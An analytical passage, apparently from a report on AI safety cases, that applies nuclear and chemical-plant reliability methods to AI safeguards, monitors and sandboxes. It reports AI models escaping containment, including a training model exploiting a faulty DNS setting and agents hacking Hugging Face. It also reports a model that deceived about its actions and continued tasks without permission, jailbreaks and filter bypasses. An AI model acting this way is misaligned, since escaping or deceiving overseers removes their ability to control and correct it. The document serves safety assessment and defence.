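**From effort to harm.** Clymer and colleagues then convert the time cost into expected harm with what they call an uplift model. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards act on *p(t)* by making everything take longer:

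p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a person who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests. *E(r)* is the extra time that safeguards add, as predicted from the red team's results. Under the equation, this person reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some people will have given up by then.

Suppose 100 people a year make an attempt. Each needs 60 requests, makes two a day and then has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards this takes 30 days, and if 50 people persist that long, five succeed on average. If the safeguards add 40 days and only ten people persist for all 70, one succeeds on average. If an average of 0.5 a year would have succeeded without the assistant, the safeguards have reduced the number of successes the assistant adds each year from 4.5 to 0.5. The developer multiplies this 0.5 by the damage per success and compares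 the result with its risk threshold.

This method is attractive because a reviewer can see how much safety each extra day of effort adds. But the answer depends heavily on how long dangerous people persist, which the developer can only estimate by asking experts. Clymer and colleagues call the method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

The measured effort needed to defeat a safeguard can also fall quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that an automated red-teaming system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons on the company's biological-weapon filters. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. If outsiders get similar tools, estimates of effort based on human testers will be too high. The roadmap also states that Anthropic cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against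 future attackers.

**Safeguards can weaken after release**, because far more people can look for weaknesses once a product is public. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by having their developer keep testing after release. If the forecast risk is heading above the threshold, the developer must correct the problem within a month, either with a repair or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

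To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, they simulate the worst case, in which one jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk doesn't rise immediately, because an attempt takes time. With their sample numbers, it passes the threshold after three months, so a one-month response is in time. They stress that the one-month figure is arbitrary and leave to future work the harms that take only a few days.

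This handles failure much better than a single red-team score does, but it depends on the developer finding out about the failure. If the risk passes the threshold after three months and the correction takes one month, the developer has two months to notice. Continuous red-teaming would probably reveal a new jailbreak in that time, but it might miss that the filters are off for one group of users unless the testers use the same types of accounts and settings as that group.

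The weakest part of the case is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for it consists of the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's contractor filters happened without an outsider. According to The Next Web, it came from a setting meant for internal use.

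### Silent failures and scheduled tests

Engineers call a failure "revealed" if people notice it when it happens. If the example company's approval software crashes, no experiment can start, and researchers complain within minutes. If it begins to approve everything, the researchers notice only that approvals are quicker. This silent failure lasts until someone tests the software or harmful code gets through.

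Safeguards are especially likely to fail unnoticed because most of the time they have nothing to stop, and a broken filter gives the same result as a working one on a harmless request. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's admission that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data did nothing for several model generations. The company discovered this while investigating a recent model's odd behaviour. According to Casar's office, Anthropic also found the attacks on real systems indirectly, through a review of its test transcripts that it began two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

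Chemical plants have the same difficulty with emergency valves, which may sit unused for years. Operators therefore run proof tests, in which they make the safety system act on purpose. An appendix to HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes the standard approximation for a safeguard that fails silently:

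average unavailability ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the failure rate and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval.

Suppose the example company's engineers leave a network route open by mistake about once every 50 months, a rate of 0.02 a month. With monthly tests, isolation is down for 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01 of the time. This is where a figure like "isolation lets through one attempt in 100" could come from. The rest of the event tree, with the halt repaired, then gives the rate of thefts:

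| How engineers find an open route | Share of time isolation is down | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm, and they close it within a day | 0.07% | 0.0004, or one in 2,500 years |
| A monthly test | 1% | 0.006, or one in 170 years |
| A yearly test | 12% | 0.072, or one in 14 years |

The engineers make the same number of mistakes in all three rows. An alarm is best where one is possible, but it is also a safeguard that can fail silently, so it needs tests too.

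HSE restricts the formula to small values and to safeguards that a plant calls on no more than once a year. The example company is outside that range because its reviewers approve six harmful attempts a year. With yearly tests, one open route could let several attempts through before anyone closed it. The true rate of thefts will also be higher if the agent searches for open routes, because more of its attempts will then happen while a route is open.

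The formula also doesn't cover a safeguard that is running but makes a mistake. The monitor's one-in-ten miss rate applies only while it is running, and the risk from any time it is off without anyone noticing is additional.

### What a test has to cover

Testing one part of a safeguard can leave the others unchecked. HSE calculates the unavailability of the sensor, the logic and the final element, such as a valve, then adds the three. A monitor has similar parts: the feed of commands, the model that evaluates them and the software that halts the job. Testers who give harmful commands directly to the model won't discover that the feed has stopped. Anthropic made a related correction to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) in April 2026, to clarify that red-teaming had covered one key component of its monitoring system and not the whole system.

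Some faults may escape every scheduled test. Such a fault stays in place until an emergency exposes it, and the chance that it is already there grows every year. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* advises that a set of tests should aim to cover every fault at some interval, because otherwise the calculated average unavailability keeps rising.

Testing a safeguard can also make it fail. The causes listed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include defects that the test introduces and mistakes about which component to disconnect or reconnect. The NRC's *FRANTIC* (1977), a computer program for calculating unavailability, accounts for such failures and for the time a component is out of service during its test. Very frequent tests can therefore make a safeguard less available. At the example company, an engineer might switch off the monitor's alerts before a test to avoid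 disturbing the reviewers, then forget to switch them back on.

Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes standards that require routine proof tests for systems meant to reduce risk more than tenfold. The example company claims a hundredfold reduction for isolation, so this rule would require it to test isolation regularly. The claim for the monitor is exactly tenfold, so the rule would not require routine tests of it, but these tests take so few resources that the company has little reason to skip them.

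Mylius's control structure includes a "periodic evaluator", which runs scheduled checks on the monitors, the human auditor and the input filters, for instance with synthetic attacks. The example company could do the same, using harmless dummy files in place of weights. It might try an outside connection every week, plant a suspicious command every day and plant a piece of bad code in the review queue every month. Each test should run until a named person has answered the alert, and a second engineer should then confirm that everything is back on.

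The first test intervals will be guesses. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, has a guideline for updating failure rates and test intervals from the operating records of oil and gas installations. If the weekly test finds two open routes in its first six months, the failure rate is more than 16 times the 0.02 a month that the company assumed. The company should then correct the estimate, test more often, and find out why its engineers keep leaving routes open.

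## Deciding which safeguards to assume have failed

The example company has put a number on each safeguard but must still decide how far its safety case may rely on those numbers. Engineers use "credit" to mean the risk reduction a safety case may claim for a safeguard. If the company takes full credit for every safeguard, the estimate is 0.006 thefts of weights a year. If it takes no credit for review, isolation or the monitor, it has to assume that every attempt succeeds, and the estimate rises to 12 a year.

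Four rules for choosing between these extremes give very different answers:

| Rule | What the company assumes | Thefts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one component may fail | Isolation is down | 0.6 |
| A whole type of safeguard may fail | Reviewers and monitor both fail to recognise harmful code | 0.12 |
| Only measured reliability counts | The monitor gets no credit, because nobody has tested it | 0.06 |
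| The worst that nobody can exclude happens | Every experiment includes an attempt, disguised well enough to fool reviewers and monitor | 120 |

Each figure is the rate while the assumption holds, so none is a forecast. If the company couldn't accept that rate, it has to change the design or the way it uses the agent.

### Any one component may fail

The nuclear industry's basic rule is the single-failure criterion. Designers assume that the component whose loss matters most has failed, then show that the plant can still do what safety requires. US regulations (reproduced by CustomsMobile) define a single failure as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. Multiple component failures caused by one occurrence still count as a single failure.

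The rule needs no probabilities, so designers can apply it to a new plant with no operating record. *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"* (2005), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the NRC, says the rule is meant to achieve high reliability through redundancy. According to the committee, searching for the most damaging failure also makes designers study a plant's weaknesses systematically, and has generally led to robust designs.

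OpenAI now applies a similar rule to its research network. In August, it described controls designed to prevent the compromise of one workload or supporting service from opening a way to the internet by itself. The example company doesn't meet that standard. If its isolation fails, only the reviewers and the monitor can stop an attempted theft, and the weights would be stolen about once every 20 months. A second network barrier, run by different engineers with different software, would help more than another reviewer.

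The rule is harder to apply to safety training, because nobody knows how often the agent would attempt a theft without it. If the agent attempted a theft in every experiment, it would make 12,000 attempts a year, and six would succeed even with the other three safeguards working normally.

Redundancy also costs money, and the single-failure criterion doesn't direct that money to the systems where redundancy helps most. The NRC's staff modelled how reducing the redundancy of different systems would change the frequency of core damage. The advisory committee reports that the effect varied by a factor of about 100, with large increases for some systems and almost none for others.

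The criterion has a more serious weakness when several things fail together. The committee's examples are shared causes, failures of support systems, damage to equipment in the same place, and multiple human errors. In principle, the legal definition covers some of these because it treats all the results of one occurrence as a single failure, but someone has to think of the occurrence before applying the definition. The NRC's *Item C-13* records an old concern about failures whose probability and consequences can't be predicted using the criterion, such as those of identical components in identical conditions, or of one sensor that serves both the control system and the protection system.

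### What a shared cause does to the numbers

If three safeguards each miss one attempt in ten and they fail independently, together they miss one attempt in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once. This cause is present in one attempt in 100. Each safeguard also fails for its own reasons in nine attempts in 100. Then:

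chance that all three fail ≈ 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107

That is about one time in 93, so a modest amount of sharing has made the combination more than ten times worse. The same sum for other amounts of sharing gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 time in 508 |
| 10% | 1 time in 93 |
| 50% | 1 time in 20 |
| All | 1 time in 10 |

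Even 1% nearly doubles the failure rate. In the 10% row, the shared cause accounts for 93% of the risk, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness lowers the failure rate only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99. Adding one that fails just as often but is immune to the shared cause lowers it to about 1 in 930.

Assuming that a whole type of safeguard may fail pushes designers towards diversity, meaning safeguards that work in different ways, because adding copies of one safeguard doesn't protect against that failure. The drawback is that they have to build a second system that may never be needed. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a type. The example company could group its reviewers with its monitor, because both have to recognise harmful code, or group the monitor with safety training, because the two share training data.

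When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) collects records of common-cause failures, it looks for why one component failed and for the "coupling mechanism" through which the same cause reached the others. Identifying coupling mechanisms helps with grouping safeguards that could fail together. The NRC also counts components that were only degraded, or that would have failed if needed. An AI company could similarly record the days when two safeguards were both down, even if there was no attempt to get past them.

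### How reactor designers came to assume that shutdown might fail

The best-documented dispute over whether to assume that a trusted safeguard has failed is about nuclear reactors. When a common fault occurs in a plant, such as a pump stopping or a valve closing, control rods enter the core within seconds and stop the nuclear reaction. Engineers call this a scram. If the rods don't move, pressure can rise enough to threaten the reactor vessel and its pipes, and the core can melt.

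In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, pointed out that a shared cause could disable the whole protection system. The manufacturers studied this and concluded that such a failure could burst the vessel or piping but had a negligible probability. In 1973 the regulator's staff proposed that designers plan for it anyway.

The NRC's *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978) explains that the staff thought plants needed shutdown systems so often, and that failure would be so serious, that the systems had to be extraordinarily reliable. The staff did not consider the systems unreliable, but they doubted that anyone could achieve or prove that level of reliability in a single system whose parts could fail from a shared cause. The manufacturers' statistics had assumed that failures were independent.

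Industry groups replied that the systems' record made failure too unlikely to design for, and that the changes would cost too much. A 1977 article in the journal of the Electric Power Research Institute called the subject a "nonproblem". The two sides' estimates of the rate ranged from as high as one in 1,000 reactor-years to below one in ten million (Lochbaum, 2018, *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*).

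In 1978 the NRC's staff tried to settle the matter with data. Commercial reactors had run for nearly 700 reactor-years, with one potential scram failure. The staff estimated that scrams failed between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000, and that each reactor would have five to eight disturbances a year in which a failed scram would be serious. These estimates implied about one dangerous event per reactor every 5,000 years. The staff's target was one in a million years, 200 times stricter.

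It would have been practically impossible to prove that a shutdown system met this target by itself. With six disturbances a year, the system could fail at most once in six million demands. By the rule of thumb used earlier for events that have never happened, showing this would take 18 million scrams without a failure, or 30,000 years of operation by 100 reactors. The staff concluded that the necessary reliability had not been demonstrated and "may well not have been attained".

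The staff soon gave up the numerical target but kept their conclusion. Hanauer (1979) explains in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram* that an independent review had found that the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated its error ranges, partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures. The staff therefore decided to choose plant modifications by engineering judgement. This change was reasonable, since doubts about the numbers weakened the staff's target no more than they weakened the industry's claim that the chance of failure was negligible. The Three Mile Island accident then delayed a decision again.

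Reactor shutdown systems began to fail. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in June 1980, 76 of 185 control rods stopped partway when operators tried to shut the reactor down. Two more attempts also failed, and the last rods went in only with an automatic scram (emergency shutdown), nearly 15 minutes after the first attempt. The affected rods vented water into the same pipework, which was probably blocked.

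At the Salem plant in New Jersey, either of two circuit breakers could shut down the reactor. On February 22, 1983, neither opened when the protection system signalled them to. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, nobody noticed that the breakers had failed, and the plant restarted. Three days later both breakers failed again, and the operators stepped in within about half a minute. Lochbaum says that improper maintenance had in effect turned the breakers' lubricating oil into glue. Salem could tolerate the loss of either breaker, but both had received the same maintenance.

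The NRC issued its rule in June 1984. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, published in 2003, uncertainty about the reliability of shutdown systems was a major factor in the decision. Plants had to install equipment that was independent of the normal protection system and different in kind:

- Pressurised-water reactors needed a separate way to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply.
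- Two of the three makes of pressurised-water reactor also needed a second shutdown system, because pressure in them would rise further.
- Boiling-water reactors needed another way to insert the rods, a separate way to stop the pumps that circulate water through the core, and enough capacity to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons.

The NRC judged the rule a success because no shutdown system had failed completely since 1984, automatic scrams had fallen from about four per reactor each year to 0.5, and the changes had cost less than expected. Lochbaum calls the rule "too little, too late". He attributes the improvement to repairs that the NRC ordered straight after Browns Ferry and Salem, and he thinks scrams would have declined anyway as plants matured.

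He may be right about what caused the improvement. But the repairs came only after incidents at two plants revealed which shared causes to fix, and he accepts that a rule ten years earlier might have prevented both. His argument is therefore a better criticism of the delay than of the assumption.

### Copies of the same software

The same problem is more clear-cut in digital safety systems. If a plant runs four copies of a protection program on four computers, a hardware fault will usually affect only one computer, but a mistake in the program will be present in all four.

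*CCF Criteria Summary*, a table on the NRC's website that appears to date from about 2020, shows one way to treat design defects. It places a digital design defect outside the design basis, unlike a single malfunction, which must be analyzed with conservative assumptions. Analysts must still assume that the defect stops the protection system from acting during each accident they study, but they may use realistic assumptions about everything else. For example, they don't have to assume that outside power is also lost, unless that loss is the event they are studying.

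In 2023 the NRC's commissioners broadened their policy on shared software defects that could disable a safety function. Applicants had usually needed a diverse backup wherever such a defect was possible. The commissioners let them use risk assessments to decide how much protection each defect requires, and in some cases to justify measures other than a diverse backup. This saves money where a defect would do little harm, but it also brings back the 1970s question of how to assign a probability to a defect that nobody has found.

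An AI company has a similar problem if it uses a copy of the agent as the monitor. If training left the agent unable to detect that a rented computer is insecure, the monitor can't detect it either. Running the monitor three times and taking a majority vote would correct random errors, but not this shared one.

### Credit for measured reliability

The advisory committee's letter also discusses an alternative in which plants would set a reliability target for each safety function and show that they meet it. Plants would need more redundancy and diversity for frequent events and less for rare ones. This would direct spending to where it reduces risk, but someone would have to work out what happens when a plant misses its target. In 2005 neither the committee nor the NRC's staff was ready to choose this approach.

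The bigger obstacle is measurement. Almost 20 years after the shutdown rule, estimates of how often the systems fail still ranged from about two to 57 times in a million demands. The NRC expected to need many more years of operation to narrow the range.

AI companies have one advantage, because they can test a monitor thousands of times without interrupting operations. If the example company plants 30 harmful commands and the monitor catches them all, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/30, or one in ten. That is just enough to support the credit the company already claims. To claim a miss rate of one in 100, the monitor would have to catch 300 in a row, and for one in 1,000 it would have to catch 3,000.

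These tests measure performance only on the commands that testers thought of, and they measure one safeguard at a time. Even if three safeguards each get perfect results, the tests don't show how often all three would miss the same attempt.

### People as safeguards

A company that lacks confidence in its software may be tempted to claim that a person will step in. When the NRC's staff developed the shutdown rule, they held that a nuclear plant should not rely on its operators during the first ten minutes of an accident. After that, it could count on an action only if the operators had the information they needed, enough time to assess it, and training in what to do.

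The Salem operators acted much faster than this, but that is weak evidence that the staff were too pessimistic, because the reactor was at low power and the operators were already standing at the right control panel to start it up. In the more severe accident at a boiling-water reactor, operators would have about two minutes to begin injecting boron. The staff's calculations assumed that operators would fail at such actions between 5% and 50% of the time. The NRC later found that plants with similar designs, procedures and training were using very different figures for their operators, and asked for a technical justification.

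In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed without justification that pilots would respond promptly and correctly if a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic system to push the aircraft's nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor failure behind it. On the two flights that crashed, killing 346 people, that failure also set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

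Separate tests of the pilots and the software could easily miss the error in this assumption, because one fault both created the need for the pilots' help and made it harder for them to give it. At the example company, a misleading comment in the code could do the same to a reviewer. A fair test would therefore include the comment, the queue of 40 jobs and the researcher asking when the experiment will start. Testing a rested reviewer on one suspicious file would justify much less credit.

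### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Safety training often combines several techniques, and a developer might want to count each as a separate safeguard. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine whether this is justified. They compare seven techniques with seven conditions that could make a technique fail, and judge each pair by argument rather than experiment. Their table gives these totals:

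| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven |
|---|---|
| The model carries its training over to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4, and 1 unclear |
| The model learns early to pretend that it is aligned | 4 |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 |
| Narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, spreads to other behaviour | 4 |
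| AI systems collude | 3, and 1 unclear |
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | 2, and 1 unclear |

The cheapest techniques overlap the most in the conditions that could defeat them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they rate highly. A second technique has another AI system rate the answers. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three techniques, and collusion could defeat the second and third. If the example company used all three, it should count them as one safeguard.

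Other combinations look better in theory, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't depend on anyone judging answers. Only dangerous generalisation clearly defeats both. But as Dung and Mai note, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

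These judgements are too tentative to use in a calculation. A shared weakness means only that two techniques could fail in the same condition, and Dung and Mai don't estimate how likely the conditions are. Their table and text also disagree in places. For example, they mark a technique called iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They describe their analysis as exploratory and uncertain.

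It is still useful for deciding where to look for shared causes. They left out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from a misaligned model, which they consider promising additions because such measures work so differently. A developer worried about shared failures should therefore add something outside the model, such as isolation, before adding a fourth kind of training.

### What OpenAI relies on at each stage

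In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI says that it relies on different protections at different stages. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds details about internal use:

| Stage | Main protections | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Sandboxing and monitoring | OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment |
| Internal use | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring | Staff can give models access to the wider internet, Slack and internal code |
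| Public release | Alignment and system-level controls | Models have broader access |

OpenAI assumes that alignment may fail during training, so it trains frontier models inside three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the live internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of this containment.

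After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also stopped assuming that containment would hold by itself, and it now monitors frontier models in most settings. On September 20, a model in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. One faulty setting seems to have been enough to get past the network barriers, despite the August aim of surviving any single compromise, but the monitoring, which worked differently from the barriers, still detected the access.

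Filters need separate treatment because developers sometimes switch them off on purpose. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI ran the July test without the filters it uses on released products, so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. A safety case for such a test cannot rely on filters. For released products, a developer can assume, as Clymer and colleagues do, that one jailbreak suddenly defeats every filter.

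As access grows, containment has to loosen and OpenAI relies more on alignment, so good evidence of alignment matters most just before release. OpenAI acted accordingly when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz recounts that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. Sandboxing could have limited the harm from such behaviour in the laboratory, but customers want a model that can act on their files and accounts.

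The weak point in this arrangement is that nobody can measure an alignment failure rate the way engineers measure a valve's. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that tests can't cover every situation and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In one study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, contrary to what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests therefore seem good enough to show that one model is safer than another, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't provide a failure rate that a safety case could multiply by other failure rates.

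### Assuming the worst that nobody can exclude

When a company can't measure something in time, it can act as if the worst plausible answer were true. OpenAI did this in August, when it could not rule out from early tests that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Campus Technology reports that the company paused Astra work that didn't meet its stronger security requirements. OpenAI had similarly planned in December 2025 as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg news item (Coulton, 2025).

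The same rule can apply to a single alarm. If OpenAI's staff receive a highest-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule can also apply when a safeguard breaks down. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can halt an AI job in OpenAI's research network within 35 seconds of an instruction. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, all the jobs connected to it are blocked, so its failure is disruptive but obvious.

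This rule suits losses that a company can't reverse, such as the escape of weights, because the loss could happen before better evidence arrives. It is also the most burdensome rule. OpenAI's August measures delayed research, and the company estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

The rule also sets no limit on how many safeguards to assume have failed. Nobody can exclude the possibility that a sufficiently capable agent would defeat all the example company's safeguards, and a company that assumed this would have to switch the agent off. In practice, a developer has to say which abilities it can exclude and why, which requires the capability tests that the rule was supposed to make less important.

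The example company could combine these rules. It could require its safeguards to protect against every scenario on its list even if any one safeguard fails, and against the theft of weights even if a whole type of safeguard fails. It would then use measurements to decide how much credit to give the remaining safeguards. It could reserve the worst-case rule for new models whose abilities it hasn't yet tested, and apply it by keeping valuable weights off any network those models can reach.

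### Evidence to ask for before allowing credit

A reviewer can start by giving a safeguard no credit, then add credit only as the company provides evidence. The first evidence to request is a record showing that the safeguard was running in the environment and at the stage where the scenario takes place. A monitor's excellent results on the research network earn it no credit in the example company's test environment, because testers switch it off there.

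The reviewer needs the success rate, the number of tests, and a sample of the test cases. A safeguard with no misses in 20 tests could still have a miss rate of 15%. If the test cases all involve obvious theft, the result is little evidence that the safeguard would catch a copying step that looks like a backup.

To check for dependence, the company should test several safeguards on the same attempts and count how often they fail together. Suppose it plants 200 attempts, of which reviewers miss 100 and the monitor misses 20. If the two were independent, about ten attempts would get past both. If 18 do, the monitor misses 18% of the attempts that reviewers miss, and the company should use that figure instead of the monitor's overall miss rate of 10%. The estimate for the theft then rises from 0.006 to about 0.011 a year. The safety case's reviewer should also ask what the safeguards share,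 because planted attempts don't test what happens when a shared service stops.

For monitoring, it matters how the company looks for misses. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes one good method. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening for further review. Because the sample is random, the company can estimate how much the screening misses. OpenAI's frontier training runs skip the first screening and go straight to the next stage, so the sample can't provide an estimate for them.

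Past incidents are another kind of evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the people who built the monitoring already knew about the incident. The September escape is better evidence because it was new to them. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. This supports crediting the monitoring with detecting an escape quickly, but not with preventing one, since the model was already on the internet when the alert came.

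If the case depends on a person, the reviewer should ask for timed trials under realistic conditions, including nights, long queues and several alarms at once. The NRC's three conditions are a good checklist. The example company's reviewers would not meet the first, because nobody tells them which network routes are open.

Finally, the reviewer should find out who produced the evidence and what they could not examine. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its outside assessors, Apollo will publish its limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines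 to confirm something, Apollo may say so, and a reviewer could then withhold credit for whatever depended on it.

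## What lists have left out, and why new systems make this worse

A reviewer can question the credit claimed for a safeguard only in scenarios that somebody has listed. Missing scenarios are harder to question, because readers have little reason to look for more when a list seems complete. Psychologists measured this effect in the 1970s using lists of reasons a car might not start.

### How little people notice a missing branch

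Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew a fault tree for "a car fails to start". It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". One group of participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees that lacked three of the named branches.

Cars don't become more reliable when someone shortens a drawing, so the share of the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". Very little of it did:

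| Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the estimates of the group that saw the full tree. That group gave the starting system, ignition and vandalism a combined 39%. People who didn't see those branches added only about six percentage points to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the branches they did see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Professional mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

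In 1988 Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo found a similar bias among hospitality managers judging why a restaurant might fail. Edward Hirt and John Castellan disputed the explanation that year, arguing that people may redefine the remaining branches. Someone who sees no branch for the battery might reasonably count a flat battery as a fault in the starting system. If so, people have overlooked less than the table suggests.

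This objection probably explains part of the result, but it does little to reduce the problem for a safety case. The right safeguard depends on the cause of a failure, and a mechanic who files a flat battery under "starting system" may replace a working starter motor. Anyone who estimates the unlisted risk is also still likely to put it too low.

The layout of a list also affects how large each risk seems. In *Fault Trees*, adding detail had only small effects on people's judgements, but splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. A company that lists sabotage as eight separate entries and accidents as one may therefore make sabotage look like the larger risk even if it isn't.

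The participants all knew about flat batteries and vandals, and would have recognised the missing causes if anyone had mentioned them. A list for a new kind of system may leave out causes that nobody has seen.

### Fukushima and the height of the wave

A list can also include a scenario in too mild a form. By 2011, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant was planning for a tsunami about six metres high, although its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one of more than 15 metres was possible. The company asked outside experts to study the calculation method further and did not raise its defences in the meantime.

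On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. Three reactor cores melted after the water disabled all but one of the emergency generators and wrecked switchboards, cooling pumps and, at several reactors, the batteries.

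The generators were there in case the grid failed, and the batteries in case the generators did. These were nominally separate safeguards, but they stood low on the same site, where a single flood could reach them all. A wave below the assumed height would have threatened none of them, but this one was far enough above it to disable nearly all of them. Nuclear designers are supposed to look for this kind of cliff edge.

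Someone checking the operator's list for missing scenarios would have found tsunamis on it and moved on. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 include both scenarios that were missing and scenarios that someone had listed but judged too unlikely or too mild. No developer has published a full list of failure scenarios for its tests and internal platforms, so outsiders have to infer which error occurred in each incident from what the safeguards were meant to stop and what the companies wrote afterwards.

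### A platform without filters

Anthropic first released models with blocking filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, which quotes Anthropic's August report, roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the record of what the filters had flagged, so anyone looking for dangerous conversations had to go back to the raw transcripts.

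Outside vendors vetted these people, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with a known type of weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model read everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served both harmless and harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. That seems reasonable, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 screened the transcripts,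 because staff would not have read a conversation it failed to flag.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was still open. It has since acknowledged that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface" and has raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's list included the threat itself, since the filters existed to stop people from getting help with weapons. It left out the possibility that the filters might not be running on some platforms. Nobody had considered those platforms at all, so the omission didn't reflect a judgment that a gap there was unlikely. Anthropic also rightly concluded that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. When a company finds an unlisted scenario, it should add it to the list and also raise its estimate of how much else is missing.

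More evidence came in April, when Anthropic confirmed, after an outside tip, that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters.

### Models that keep trying

Some scenarios are missing from lists because earlier systems made them seem irrelevant. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, but the new one often kept looking for a way around them.

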